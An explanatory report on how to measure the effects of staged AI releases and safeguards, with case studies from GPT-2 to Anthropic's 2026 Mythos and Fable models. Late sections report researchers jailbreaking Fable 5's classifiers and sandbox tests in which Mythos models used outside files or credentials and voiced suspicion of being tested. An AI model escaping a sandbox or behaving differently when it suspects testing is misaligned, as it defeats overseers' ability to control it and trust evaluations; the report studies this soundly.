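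Regression discontinuity can't isolate the effect of one safeguard if the same cut-off switches on several. If accounts with a score of 70 or more also get a stricter classifier and a lower usage limit, the fall of 8 is the joint effect of all three safeguards. An age cut-off has the same problem if a service changes its content rules, parental controls and classifier settings when users turn 18.

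An earlier period may help separate the safeguards' effects if the developer added them at different times. Suppose the drop at the cut-off was 5 in May, when only monitoring applied there, and 8 in June, after the developer added the stricter classifier. The extra drop of 3 is the classifier's effect on accounts that already had monitoring, provided that the effect of monitoring stayed the same and nothing else changed at the cut-off. A developer could also keep the effects separate from the start by using a cut-off of 65 for one safeguard and 75 for the other.

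### Withdrawing one change

A developer can learn more about a package by withdrawing one part of it. In the earlier example of a classifier and an access limit, switching off only the classifier would raise the rate from 10 to 16, one of the two missing values. The rate wouldn't return to 40, because the access limit would still be working.

To find the other missing value, the developer would have to restore the classifier and lift the access limit. Repeating a reversal also makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the results. An unrelated event could raise the rate in the week the developer turns the classifier off, but another such event probably wouldn't lower it in the week the classifier is turned back on. A switchback is a planned series of reversals with random timing.

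Reversals can mislead when the first change has had a lasting effect on users. Suppose people whose requests the classifier blocked have moved to a competitor and don't notice when the developer turns the classifier off. The rate stays at 10, so the classifier appears to have done nothing, although it drove those users away. To get past the classifier, other users may have learned jailbreaks that also weaken the model's refusals. If those jailbreaks raise the rate to 22 once the classifier is off, when it would otherwise have been 16, the developer will credit the classifier with a reduction of 12, twice the real figure of 6.

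The timing of a withdrawal can also bias the result. Developers are most likely to loosen a safeguard when complaints peak, and complaints would often have fallen from that peak anyway. Announcing the change may create a separate problem by attracting people who want to test what the model will now do.

### LinkedIn's use of member data

LinkedIn's changing rules on training data are an example of a reversal. The company began using members' data to train its generative AI models in August 2024, stopped for members in Hong Kong on 11 October, and resumed there on 3 November 2025. In *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets*, Chen, Gao and colleagues used these dates to study whether the restriction made it harder to match workers with jobs.

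Their main analysis is a difference-in-differences comparison of firms in Hong Kong and Singapore, where LinkedIn had no such restriction. It covers the 12 months before and after October 2024:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the restriction | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| **Monthly turnover (arrivals and departures per employee)** | +0.0020 | +15% |
| **Average time in a job** | −3.8 days | −0.7% |
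| **Time a vacancy stayed advertised** | +3.4 days | +11% |
| **Share of vacancies matched to a new hire** | −1.4 points | −5.7% |

The effect on time in a job was only marginally significant. The team found no clear change in the number of LinkedIn vacancies, which suggests that employers hadn't moved to other sites.

As a placebo test, Chen and colleagues pretended that the restriction had started on 11 October 2023. They found no significant effect on turnover or time in a job. The 95% interval for turnover runs from about −0.0025 to +0.0003, which counts against a false rise as large as 0.0020. The interval for time in a job runs from about −4.0 to +2.0 days, which is too wide to rule out a false fall of 3.8 days.

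The reversal is the study's most useful check. After LinkedIn resumed using Hong Kong data, the share of vacancies matched to new hires rose significantly. That share had fallen after the restriction, so a lasting, unrelated decline in Hong Kong's job market is a less likely explanation. Turnover and time in a job recovered more gradually. In app reviews, complaints about LinkedIn's recommendations rose in Hong Kong after the restriction and returned to their earlier level after the restoration. But LinkedIn resumed the practice as part of a global update to its data policy, and anything else in that update could have contributed.

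The team also looked for a break when LinkedIn began using the data. Turnover fell immediately by about 0.004 in both Hong Kong and Singapore. This fits their explanation, but both places got the change at the same time, so neither could serve as an untouched comparison. A seasonal change in hiring or another global update to LinkedIn would have looked the same.

LinkedIn began using Hong Kong members' data in August, so the practice covered only about two of the 12 months before the restriction. Much of the estimated effect could therefore reflect an improvement in Singapore, where the practice continued, rather than a deterioration in Hong Kong.

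The choice of comparison markets matters even more. When Chen and colleagues added South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, the effect on turnover shrank from 0.0020 to 0.0002, while the effect on time in a job grew from −3.8 to −5.1 days. They described the results as similar, but the turnover results were not. Having hundreds of thousands of monthly records doesn't solve this problem, because only one market had the restriction. If the team had tested for chance by assigning the restriction to each of the five markets in turn, the lowest possible p-value would have been 0.2.

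### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Users don't always lose access when a service withdraws it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a platform for sharing code.

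Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, about half the usual 2.4%. Over the next three business days, the estimated fall was 0.3 points and no longer statistically significant. As negative controls, the researchers used activities that ChatGPT does little to help with, such as adding members to a project, and found no effect.

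They also found signs that people were working around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymous browsing network, rose by about 9%. These figures come from a synthetic control built from other EU countries. They cover all Italian internet users, so they don't show that the programmers whose output recovered were the ones who got around the ban.

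A year later, the same researchers replaced this analysis with a larger one that gave different results. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days after the ban, but the effect then shrank. Italian users also closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements).

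Easter was a possible confounder, because the ban began a week before the holiday. One placebo test therefore used the working week before Good Friday in 2022, and another used a start date shortly before the real one. Neither produced a similar pattern, which makes the newer results more credible. The earlier 50% fall now looks like weak evidence, because it concerned a rare event in one group of users and broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

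*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. The study compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT reduced their measure of productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Regaining it increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. These headline results concern different outcomes, so they don't show a full reversal. The case would be stronger if the same measure fell during the ban and recovered afterwards.

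Bonabi and colleagues argued that four days are too few to see a tool's effects on software projects. That is plausible, but if most programmers had found a way around the ban within days, its effect should have shrunk over the following weeks. Their checks suggested that VPNs and other AI tools hadn't materially affected their results. The studies therefore differ on the size of the effect and the importance of workarounds. They measure only the loss of ChatGPT, since GitHub's AI coding assistant remained available in Italy.

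Workarounds appear to be common where restrictions last longer. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) used distinctive words such as "delve" to estimate how many scientific preprints had been written with ChatGPT's help. Use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI restricts access, including China and Russia, than elsewhere. The restrictions didn't prevent use, but this doesn't mean that they increased it, because scientists in those countries may need more help with English.

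When people excluded from a staged release get access anyway, the effect of access looks smaller than it is. Suppose access to a new model raises a group's rate of misuse by 10 per 100,000 sessions. If 40% of the excluded group borrow accounts or use a VPN to get access, and they behave like everyone else, the difference between the groups is only 6 per 100,000.

### Anthropic's overlapping faults

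Several changes are easier to tell apart when they reach different users at different times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs the models on its own API and also offers them through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI:

| Fault | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI |
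|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests sent to the wrong servers** | Sonnet 4 from 5 August, peaking at 16% of requests | Sonnet 4 from 12 August, peaking at 0.18% | Under 0.0004%, from 27 August |
| **Corrupted text** | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | None | None |
| **Error in selecting words** | Haiku 3.5 from late August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None | None |

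Of the three faults, only the routing error could explain worse answers from Sonnet 4 before 25 August. Only the corruption was known to affect Opus 4.1, and only the selection error was known to affect Haiku 3.5. An evaluator could use these cases to estimate each fault's effect separately, which would have been impossible if all three had reached every model on the same day.

The faults are hardest to separate for Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API from 25 August to 2 September, when at least two of them, the routing error and the corruption, overlapped. Comparing it with Sonnet 4 on Bedrock would remove the effects of anything that changed on both platforms, but not those of the routing error, which was much more common on the API. Anthropic reversed the change behind the corruption on 2 September and began deploying the routing fix two days later, so problems that disappeared between those dates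 were more likely to have come from the corruption. But two days of data would give only an imprecise estimate.

The faults also show how one change can hide the effect of another. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a different problem in how the model selects words. It removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause, and the removal exposed an older fault. The workaround and the older fault interacted, since the fault had little effect while the workaround was in place and a larger one afterwards.

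Anthropic didn't recognise the pattern at the time because its tests missed the decline, privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and some users reported serious problems while others had none. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with a routine change that day in how it distributed traffic, which had sent more requests to the wrong servers. Even afterwards, it couldn't establish whether the selection error had affected Sonnet 4, so it reversed the change there as a precaution.

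A similar problem arose with Claude Code in spring 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic reduced the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. A fault introduced on 26 March made the model lose its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to write shorter answers, which it withdrew four days later. Because the dates were staggered, only one of these changes was in effect during some periods, such as the three weeks before 26 March.

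The instruction to write shorter answers was introduced with a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing Opus 4.7 with its predecessor would have mixed the effects of the two changes. But Opus 4.6 was also given the instruction, with no change of model. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing found no decline in quality, but broader tests during the investigation, which removed parts of the instructions to measure their effects, found a 3% drop for both models.

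## What the published record of real releases shows

Developers usually publish more about what they released, and when, than about what happened as a result. GPT-2's record is the easiest to interpret because OpenAI changed fewer things at each stage than Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models in 2026.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, also called parameters:

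| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | 124 million | – |
| **May** | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| **August** | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| **November** | 1.5 billion | A more accurate detector |

Size was therefore not the only change. If machine-written spam had fallen after May or November, the new detectors could have been the reason.

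OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build a tool such as a spambot, and highly skilled groups, including state-backed ones. They found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no actual misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. By November, OpenAI considered the threat from less skilled groups less immediate than it had first thought.

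This method can find only people who talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups are hard to monitor, and that OpenAI couldn't devote significant resources to countering them. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could run GPT-2 on their own computer without leaving a record, so OpenAI didn't know how often people used the model or what share of misuse it would have noticed. An evaluator needs both numbers to turn zero observed cases into an upper limit on the rate of misuse.

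OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it announced the largest model, so the finding covers public use of only the three smaller ones. OpenAI had warned in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans. If misuse had been common, OpenAI might not have released the largest model, so the completed releases on record may be the ones that went well.

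Other developers replicated GPT-2, which makes it harder to say what would have happened without staging. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. One group of students published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, while another student decided not to publish his. NVIDIA trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI noted in November that larger models had been released since August, but it kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

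Staging delayed access by less than nine months for anyone able to use one of these copies. But staging may also have delayed the copies. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar approaches. If they did so because of OpenAI's example, staging had an effect beyond GPT-2 that wouldn't appear in a count of GPT-2 misuse.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI learned from the public stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. But the researchers had tested that model privately, so OpenAI could have learned the same thing by delaying the release without any public stages. OpenAI did learn from the public stages what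 people would build with the smaller models, such as a tool that completes computer code, and this made it more confident that larger ones would be useful.

The absence of known misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, that GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to criminals, or that OpenAI didn't see the misuse. Staging had a large effect on misuse only if the first explanation is right, and we can't tell from the record which one is.

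### A change log for Mythos and Fable

Anthropic staged its release of Claude Mythos Preview by choosing who got access and which safeguards they had. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, April 2026) announced that 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

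The table lists the main changes after that, with written rules and automated safeguards in separate columns. A dash means Anthropic announced no major change, although it may have made some without announcing them.

| Date (2026) | Policy | Testing | Access | Safeguards | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 April** | Defensive work only | – | Mythos Preview opens to Glasswing partners | – | About 50 organisations |
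| **2 June** | – | – | Glasswing expands | – | About 150 more organisations |
| **9 June** | 30-day data retention | Attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Fable 5 opens to everyone, Mythos 5 to partners | New classifiers on Fable 5 | The public joins |
| **11 June** | – | – | – | Covert limit on AI development becomes a visible fallback | – |
| **12 June** | US export controls | – | Suspension of both models | – | Nobody |
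| **26 June** | US approval for some organisations | – | Mythos 5 begins to return | – | Some US organisations |
| **1 July** | End of export controls (30 June) | Government tests and a bug-reporting programme | Fable 5 returns with new usage limits | New cyber classifier | The public returns |
| **20 July** | – | – | Fable 5 joins some subscription plans | – | – |
| **August** | – | – | More defenders get Mythos 5 | Looser biology safeguards | More security teams |
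| **1 September** | New rules on privacy and on finding vulnerabilities | – | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with lower costs for some users | Fewer interventions | – |
| **6 October** | New eligibility rules | – | Three tiers of verified access | Different settings for each tier | Verified individuals join |
| **9 November** | – | Tests by three outside organisations | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, at a lower price | Fewer blocks | – |

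Only two dates in the log, 11 June and 20 July, have a change in just one column. On 11 June, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic replaced Fable 5's covert limit on advanced AI development work with an open fallback to an Opus model. Fable 5 had notified users from the start when it handed over a request about hacking or biology.

The change from a covert limit to a visible one may be weak evidence of the effect of telling users about a safeguard, because the limit affected very little traffic and the visible version had been running for about a day when the company suspended the model. Researchers were also protesting about the covert limit that week, so some of the requests the limit covered may have been attempts to test it.

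The change on 20 July is more useful because it made Fable 5 cheaper for some subscribers but not for customers who pay per use through the API. An evaluator who had misuse rates for both groups could use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of cheaper access. The main complication is that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public 11 days earlier, and subscribers may have been more likely than API customers to try it.

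### What Glasswing's partners found

The restricted stage produced the most detailed results in the record. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. These are the results for vulnerabilities in the open-source projects that the model rated high or critical:

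| Step | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| **Rated high or critical by the model** | 6,202 |
| **Checked, mostly by outside security firms** | 1,752 |
| **Found to be real** | 1,587 |
| **Confirmed as high or critical** | 1,094 |
| **Reported to the people who maintain the software** | 530 |
| **Patched** | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking first, at the maintainers' request. Of the vulnerabilities that reviewers checked, 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Applying the 62% to all 6,202 gives Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This assumes that the 4,450 not yet checked are like those already checked. If reviewers began with the most convincing ones and only 40% of the rest turn out to be serious, the total would be about 2,900.

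Only 14% of the reported vulnerabilities had patches. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Its figure of two weeks for an average patch may be too low, because it leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only vulnerabilities that already had patches.

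These results are good evidence that Mythos Preview can find real vulnerabilities. To estimate the effect of early access, an evaluator would also need to know what the same organisations would have found and fixed without it. Anthropic offered before-and-after comparisons instead. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast, and Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

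But more than the model changed for the partners. Anthropic had promised them and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits, and they had joined a prominent project to find vulnerabilities. They might have found many of the same flaws with an older model if they had given it as much time and computing power. On the other hand, Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, so the new model had fewer easy ones left to find. The comparison could therefore overstate or understate the model's contribution.

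An evaluator could use the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June as a comparison group for the first 50, and compare the change in the number of serious flaws each group fixed for April and May. However, the new group covered industries such as power, water and healthcare that weren't well represented in the first (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Hospitals and software companies may have been fixing flaws at increasingly different rates even without Mythos Preview.

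Even a valid estimate of the extra patches wouldn't measure the harm prevented. Suppose early access leads partners to fix 1,000 serious flaws, but they would have fixed 300 of them in the same period anyway, so early access is responsible for 700 of the fixes. If attackers would have exploited only 20 of those 700 flaws before an ordinary patch arrived, early access prevented 20 attacks. If maintainers neglected other repairs to deal with the new reports, the evaluator would have to subtract any resulting attacks from the 20.

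Part of the benefit also didn't depend on restricted access. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through a product called Claude Security. This total isn't comparable to the 75 patches in open-source projects, because the 75 covers only serious flaws. Anthropic also noted that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

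It isn't clear that the restricted stage improved Fable 5's safeguards either. In April, Anthropic planned to introduce and refine new safeguards with an Opus model first, because that model posed less risk. Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview for work that the safeguards would have blocked, such as searching for vulnerabilities and simulating attacks, so their use gave little evidence of how often a classifier would interrupt the public. If Anthropic learned more about its classifiers from the early use of Opus than from Glasswing, that part of Fable 5's safety didn't come from restricting Mythos.

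### Fable 5 against Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them might seem to isolate the effect of Fable's safeguards. In live use it doesn't, because the two configurations also have different users. Here are invented rates of harmful completions about hacking, per 100,000 sessions:

| | Cyber safeguards on | Cyber safeguards lifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | 5 (Fable 5) | 60 (nobody has this) |
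| **Vetted organisations** | 0.5 (partners using Fable 5) | 2 (Mythos 5) |

The safeguards prevent 55 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions among the public and 1.5 among the vetted partner organisations. Comparing Fable 5's public users with Mythos 5's partners makes the safeguards look harmful, because the public's rate is 5 with them and the partners' rate is 2 without them. Anthropic could estimate the 1.5 if it recorded which partners also used Fable 5, although they would probably choose different tasks for each model. It can't observe the public's unprotected rate of 60 unless it gives the public a model without safeguards.

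A laboratory comparison of the two configurations is more informative, because both can receive the same requests. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when its classifiers blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The tasks didn't include any attempt to get past the safeguards, so the result applies to people who ask openly for help with hacking, who are probably the easiest to stop.

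Since October, verified users have had more than one set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids. Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access, which has a default limit of 25 approved users per organisation.

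The tiers have the same problem as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because stricter vetting comes with looser safeguards. If organisations with Specialized Access misuse the models less than those with Defense Access, the reason could be the background checks, the limit on users or the organisations' own security controls. Anthropic may also detect a smaller share of misuse at some organisations than at others, because it normally requires members to let it retain their data but exempts some that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

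The waiting list may offer a better comparison. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. An evaluator could compare firms that have just received Red Team Access with similar firms still waiting with Defense Access. If the wait depended only on when a firm applied, this comparison would come close to isolating the effect of looser safeguards. But firms with clearer evidence of their work get faster decisions, and they may also be less likely to misuse the model.

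### The suspension

The suspension in June was an abrupt change in access that Anthropic didn't choose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The suspension is harder to use as a natural experiment than Italy's ChatGPT ban, which economists used to study programmers' output, because that output hadn't prompted the ban. The US government ordered the suspension after learning that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, which is the kind of failure an evaluation of those safeguards would count.

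This makes the period before the suspension a poor baseline. Suppose researchers report an average of four successful bypasses a week, and a government is most likely to act in an unusually bad week, such as one with nine. The number will probably fall towards four afterwards even if nothing else changes. Anyone who compares the week of the order with a later week will credit the developer's response with a fall that was mostly due to chance.

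Fable 5's baseline is also very short, with only three days of public use. Those were launch days, when curious people were probably testing what the model would refuse. An interrupted time series can't estimate a trend from three such days, and no later period had the original safeguards without the July classifier.

The order could have produced a comparison group. It prohibited access only by foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended the models for everyone. If it could have checked, American users would have kept Fable 5 while others lost it, and an evaluator could have compared how each group's use of other models changed. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.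 Such controls would make a future order easier to study.

Mythos 5's return may provide some of the missing information. The government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, while foreign partners and the remaining US organisations waited longer. If the government chose by nationality rather than past performance, an evaluator could estimate how access to Mythos 5 affected defenders by comparing the number of flaws that US and foreign partners fixed over the following weeks. The comparison would provide no information about Fable 5's safeguards, and the effect of access might be small because Anthropic said that its other models remained available.

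### The return on 1 July

Several things changed at once when Fable 5 came back. In its account, Anthropic described a new classifier, tests by government researchers and a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers can report security faults. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and would then have to pay for further use. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got access later.

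These changes could push the evidence in different directions:

| Change | Likely effect on harmful completions per session | Likely effect on reported jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| **New classifier** | Fewer | Fewer |
| **HackerOne programme** | Fewer once Anthropic repairs the faults | More |
| **Usage limits** | Unclear, because the mix of users changes | Fewer |
| **Publicity about the suspension** | More, if people come to test the safeguards | More |
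| **Later return on cloud services** | Unclear, because the mix of users changes | Fewer |

A rise or fall in reported jailbreaks in July therefore wouldn't show whether the safeguards had improved. Anthropic's tests of the classifier can't show this either, because they measured how well it blocks one technique, not how much it reduced misuse after 1 July.

Before Fable 5's later return on cloud services, an evaluator could compare businesses that normally use Claude through those services with businesses that use Anthropic's own platform. This might help to show the effect of access, but it couldn't separate that effect from the new classifier's, because both groups would get the classifier along with Fable 5. The comparison would also understate the effect of access if cloud customers opened accounts with Anthropic to avoid waiting.

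Some of what Anthropic promised when it announced Fable 5's return could affect only later releases. It agreed to give government partners early access to new models and their safeguards, and to share information quickly about serious jailbreaks. If the next model is safer, possible reasons would include these arrangements and anything Anthropic learned from Fable 5's users.

### Later versions

From September, the model also changed between stages. Axios suggested that the combination of changes on 1 September could become "the new playbook for a release". If that happens, the effect of each change will remain hard to estimate, because changes made in response to customers' complaints about price and privacy will come on the same days as safety improvements.

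The November release followed this pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models that produce text up to 30% faster than the previous versions. The price was $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), compared with $10 for Fable 5 at its launch. Faster and cheaper models may attract different users and encourage existing users to try more ambitious tasks.

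Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds of block, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of the blocks with Fable 5.1, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

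Some of the fall in blocks could also have come from users moving to Mythos. In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to more security professionals, who are among the users most likely to trigger Fable's cyber classifier. If many of them had left Fable by November, blocks would have fallen even with an unchanged classifier. Anthropic can rule this out if it tested both versions on the same requests or assigned users to them at random. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* described the eliminated blocks as "unnecessary", but a fall in all blocks could include justified ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

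The underlying model's behaviour changed too. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), and most of the tasks were impossible to complete without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If incidents of Claude exceeding its instructions became rarer between June and November, better training could explain the fall even if staged access contributed nothing. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so the 3.1% may understate what it would do in ordinary use.

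### GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's restricted stages were much shorter than Anthropic's. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers on 26 June and opened it to the public on 9 July, 13 days later. Anthropic had restricted its first Mythos-class model for 63 days before launching Fable 5.

OpenAI wanted Sol's preview to show whether its safeguards limited misuse, but 20 selected customers were too few to show much. Suppose that none of them misused the model, and that misuse depends mainly on which customer has access. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.14, so at 95% confidence, up to 14% of similar customers could still be misusers. The preview was better suited to checking whether the safeguards interrupted legitimate work, because false positives are common enough to show up among a few busy customers.

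Sol also complicates the evaluation of Fable 5. It launched publicly eight days after Fable 5 returned, so some people who wanted to test or misuse a new model may have switched to Sol. Using Sol as a comparison wouldn't solve this problem, because each company's release affected the other's users.

GPT-6 Astra also had a short first stage. OpenAI said on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that a limited set of organisations would get the model from 3 September and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the coming days. OpenAI also planned to offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Comparing Daybreak's members with the public would therefore mix the effects of the safeguards with the effects of how users were selected, as it does for Mythos and Fable. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according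 to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

Comparing these releases with each other may not show whether longer restricted stages reduce misuse, because developers are likely to restrict a model for longer when they expect it to be more dangerous. Suppose a restricted stage always halves misuse, and a developer uses one only for models that would otherwise have a misuse rate of 40. Less dangerous models have a rate of 10 and go straight to the public. The staged models end up with a rate of 20, twice that of the others, even though staging halved their misuse. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication, and it arises when doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients.

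### How developers, the government and critics interpret the events

Anthropic and the US government treated the bypass very differently. Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding and argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. As a safety margin, it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In its view, the researchers had got some requests within that margin past the classifiers but hadn't reached anything dangerous.

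The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Fable 5's safeguards failed within three days if any request that gets past a classifier counts, but Anthropic's tests suggest that they didn't fail in this case if only help that people couldn't get from other models counts. An evaluator who chose the definition after hearing about the bypass could support either side.

The government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic, which said that the order cited national security without giving specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic's own account changed between 12 June, when it described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and 30 June, when it added that the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

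The decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right, because the government may have decided either that the new classifier had fixed a serious fault or that the fault had never been serious. Anthropic trained the classifier and challenged the importance of the original report during the same two and a half weeks, so the timing fits both explanations. Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to advanced AI.

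Critics can point to how quickly Anthropic's view of its safeguards changed. On 2 June, the company wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later, it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The work may have been close to completion, since Anthropic had doubled the number of staff on it in the month before the launch. But the announcements don't identify a test result or a lesson from Glasswing that changed the company's mind.

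*Behold Mythos!*, an article DeepLearning.AI published after the launch, noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available yet. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned in a joint report that attackers using AI could find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than organisations could patch them. Glasswing's low number of patches in May is consistent with that warning.

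Anthropic responded to both the shortage of tools for finding vulnerabilities and the shortage of people to fix them. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), it widened access to Mythos 5 in August and offered $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers make fixes. If patching speeds up after August, early access and the credits will both be possible causes.

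## The data that would separate the effects

An evaluator could separate the effect of early access from that of the credits if Anthropic listed which open-source projects received each, and when. Much of the data missing from the published record is routine information like this, which a developer can collect with little effort from the first day of a release but can't easily reconstruct afterwards.

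### What changed, and for whom

The most basic record is a change log, which lists every change to the model, safeguards, policy, testing and access, with its date and time and the users it affected. The log shows which changes happened together, and analyzing the dates cannot separate the effects of those changes. A log that outsiders piece together from announcements, like the one for Mythos and Fable, leaves out changes the company thought too minor to announce. The log should also give the reason for each change, because if an unusually bad week prompted a change, that week is a poor baseline for measuring the change's effect.

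The developer also needs to record when each user entered an access tier and under what rule. Otherwise an evaluator can't tell whether a tier's rate changed because of its safeguards or because of who joined. If the rule set a cutoff on a risk score or a waiting list, the evaluator may be able to compare users just above and just below it. The database also has to keep each user's past tiers. If it stores only the current tier, a firm that moved to a higher tier in October will appear in that tier in July's figures too.

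Version tags on every session are more useful than release dates because changes rarely reach everyone at once. Suppose a classifier cuts the rate of harmful completions from 20 to 10 per 100,000 sessions, but covers only 40% of sessions on its first day. The rate for the whole day is 16, so an evaluator who knows only the date would find a reduction of 4. With tags, they could compare sessions with and without the classifier and find the full reduction of 10, provided the developer didn't update its safest customers first.

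Each answer needs a tag naming the model that produced it, because one session can involve several models. According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is biology. If Anthropic tagged only the session, an evaluator could wrongly attribute a harmful answer from either Opus model to Fable.

### Changes in the safeguards or in the requests

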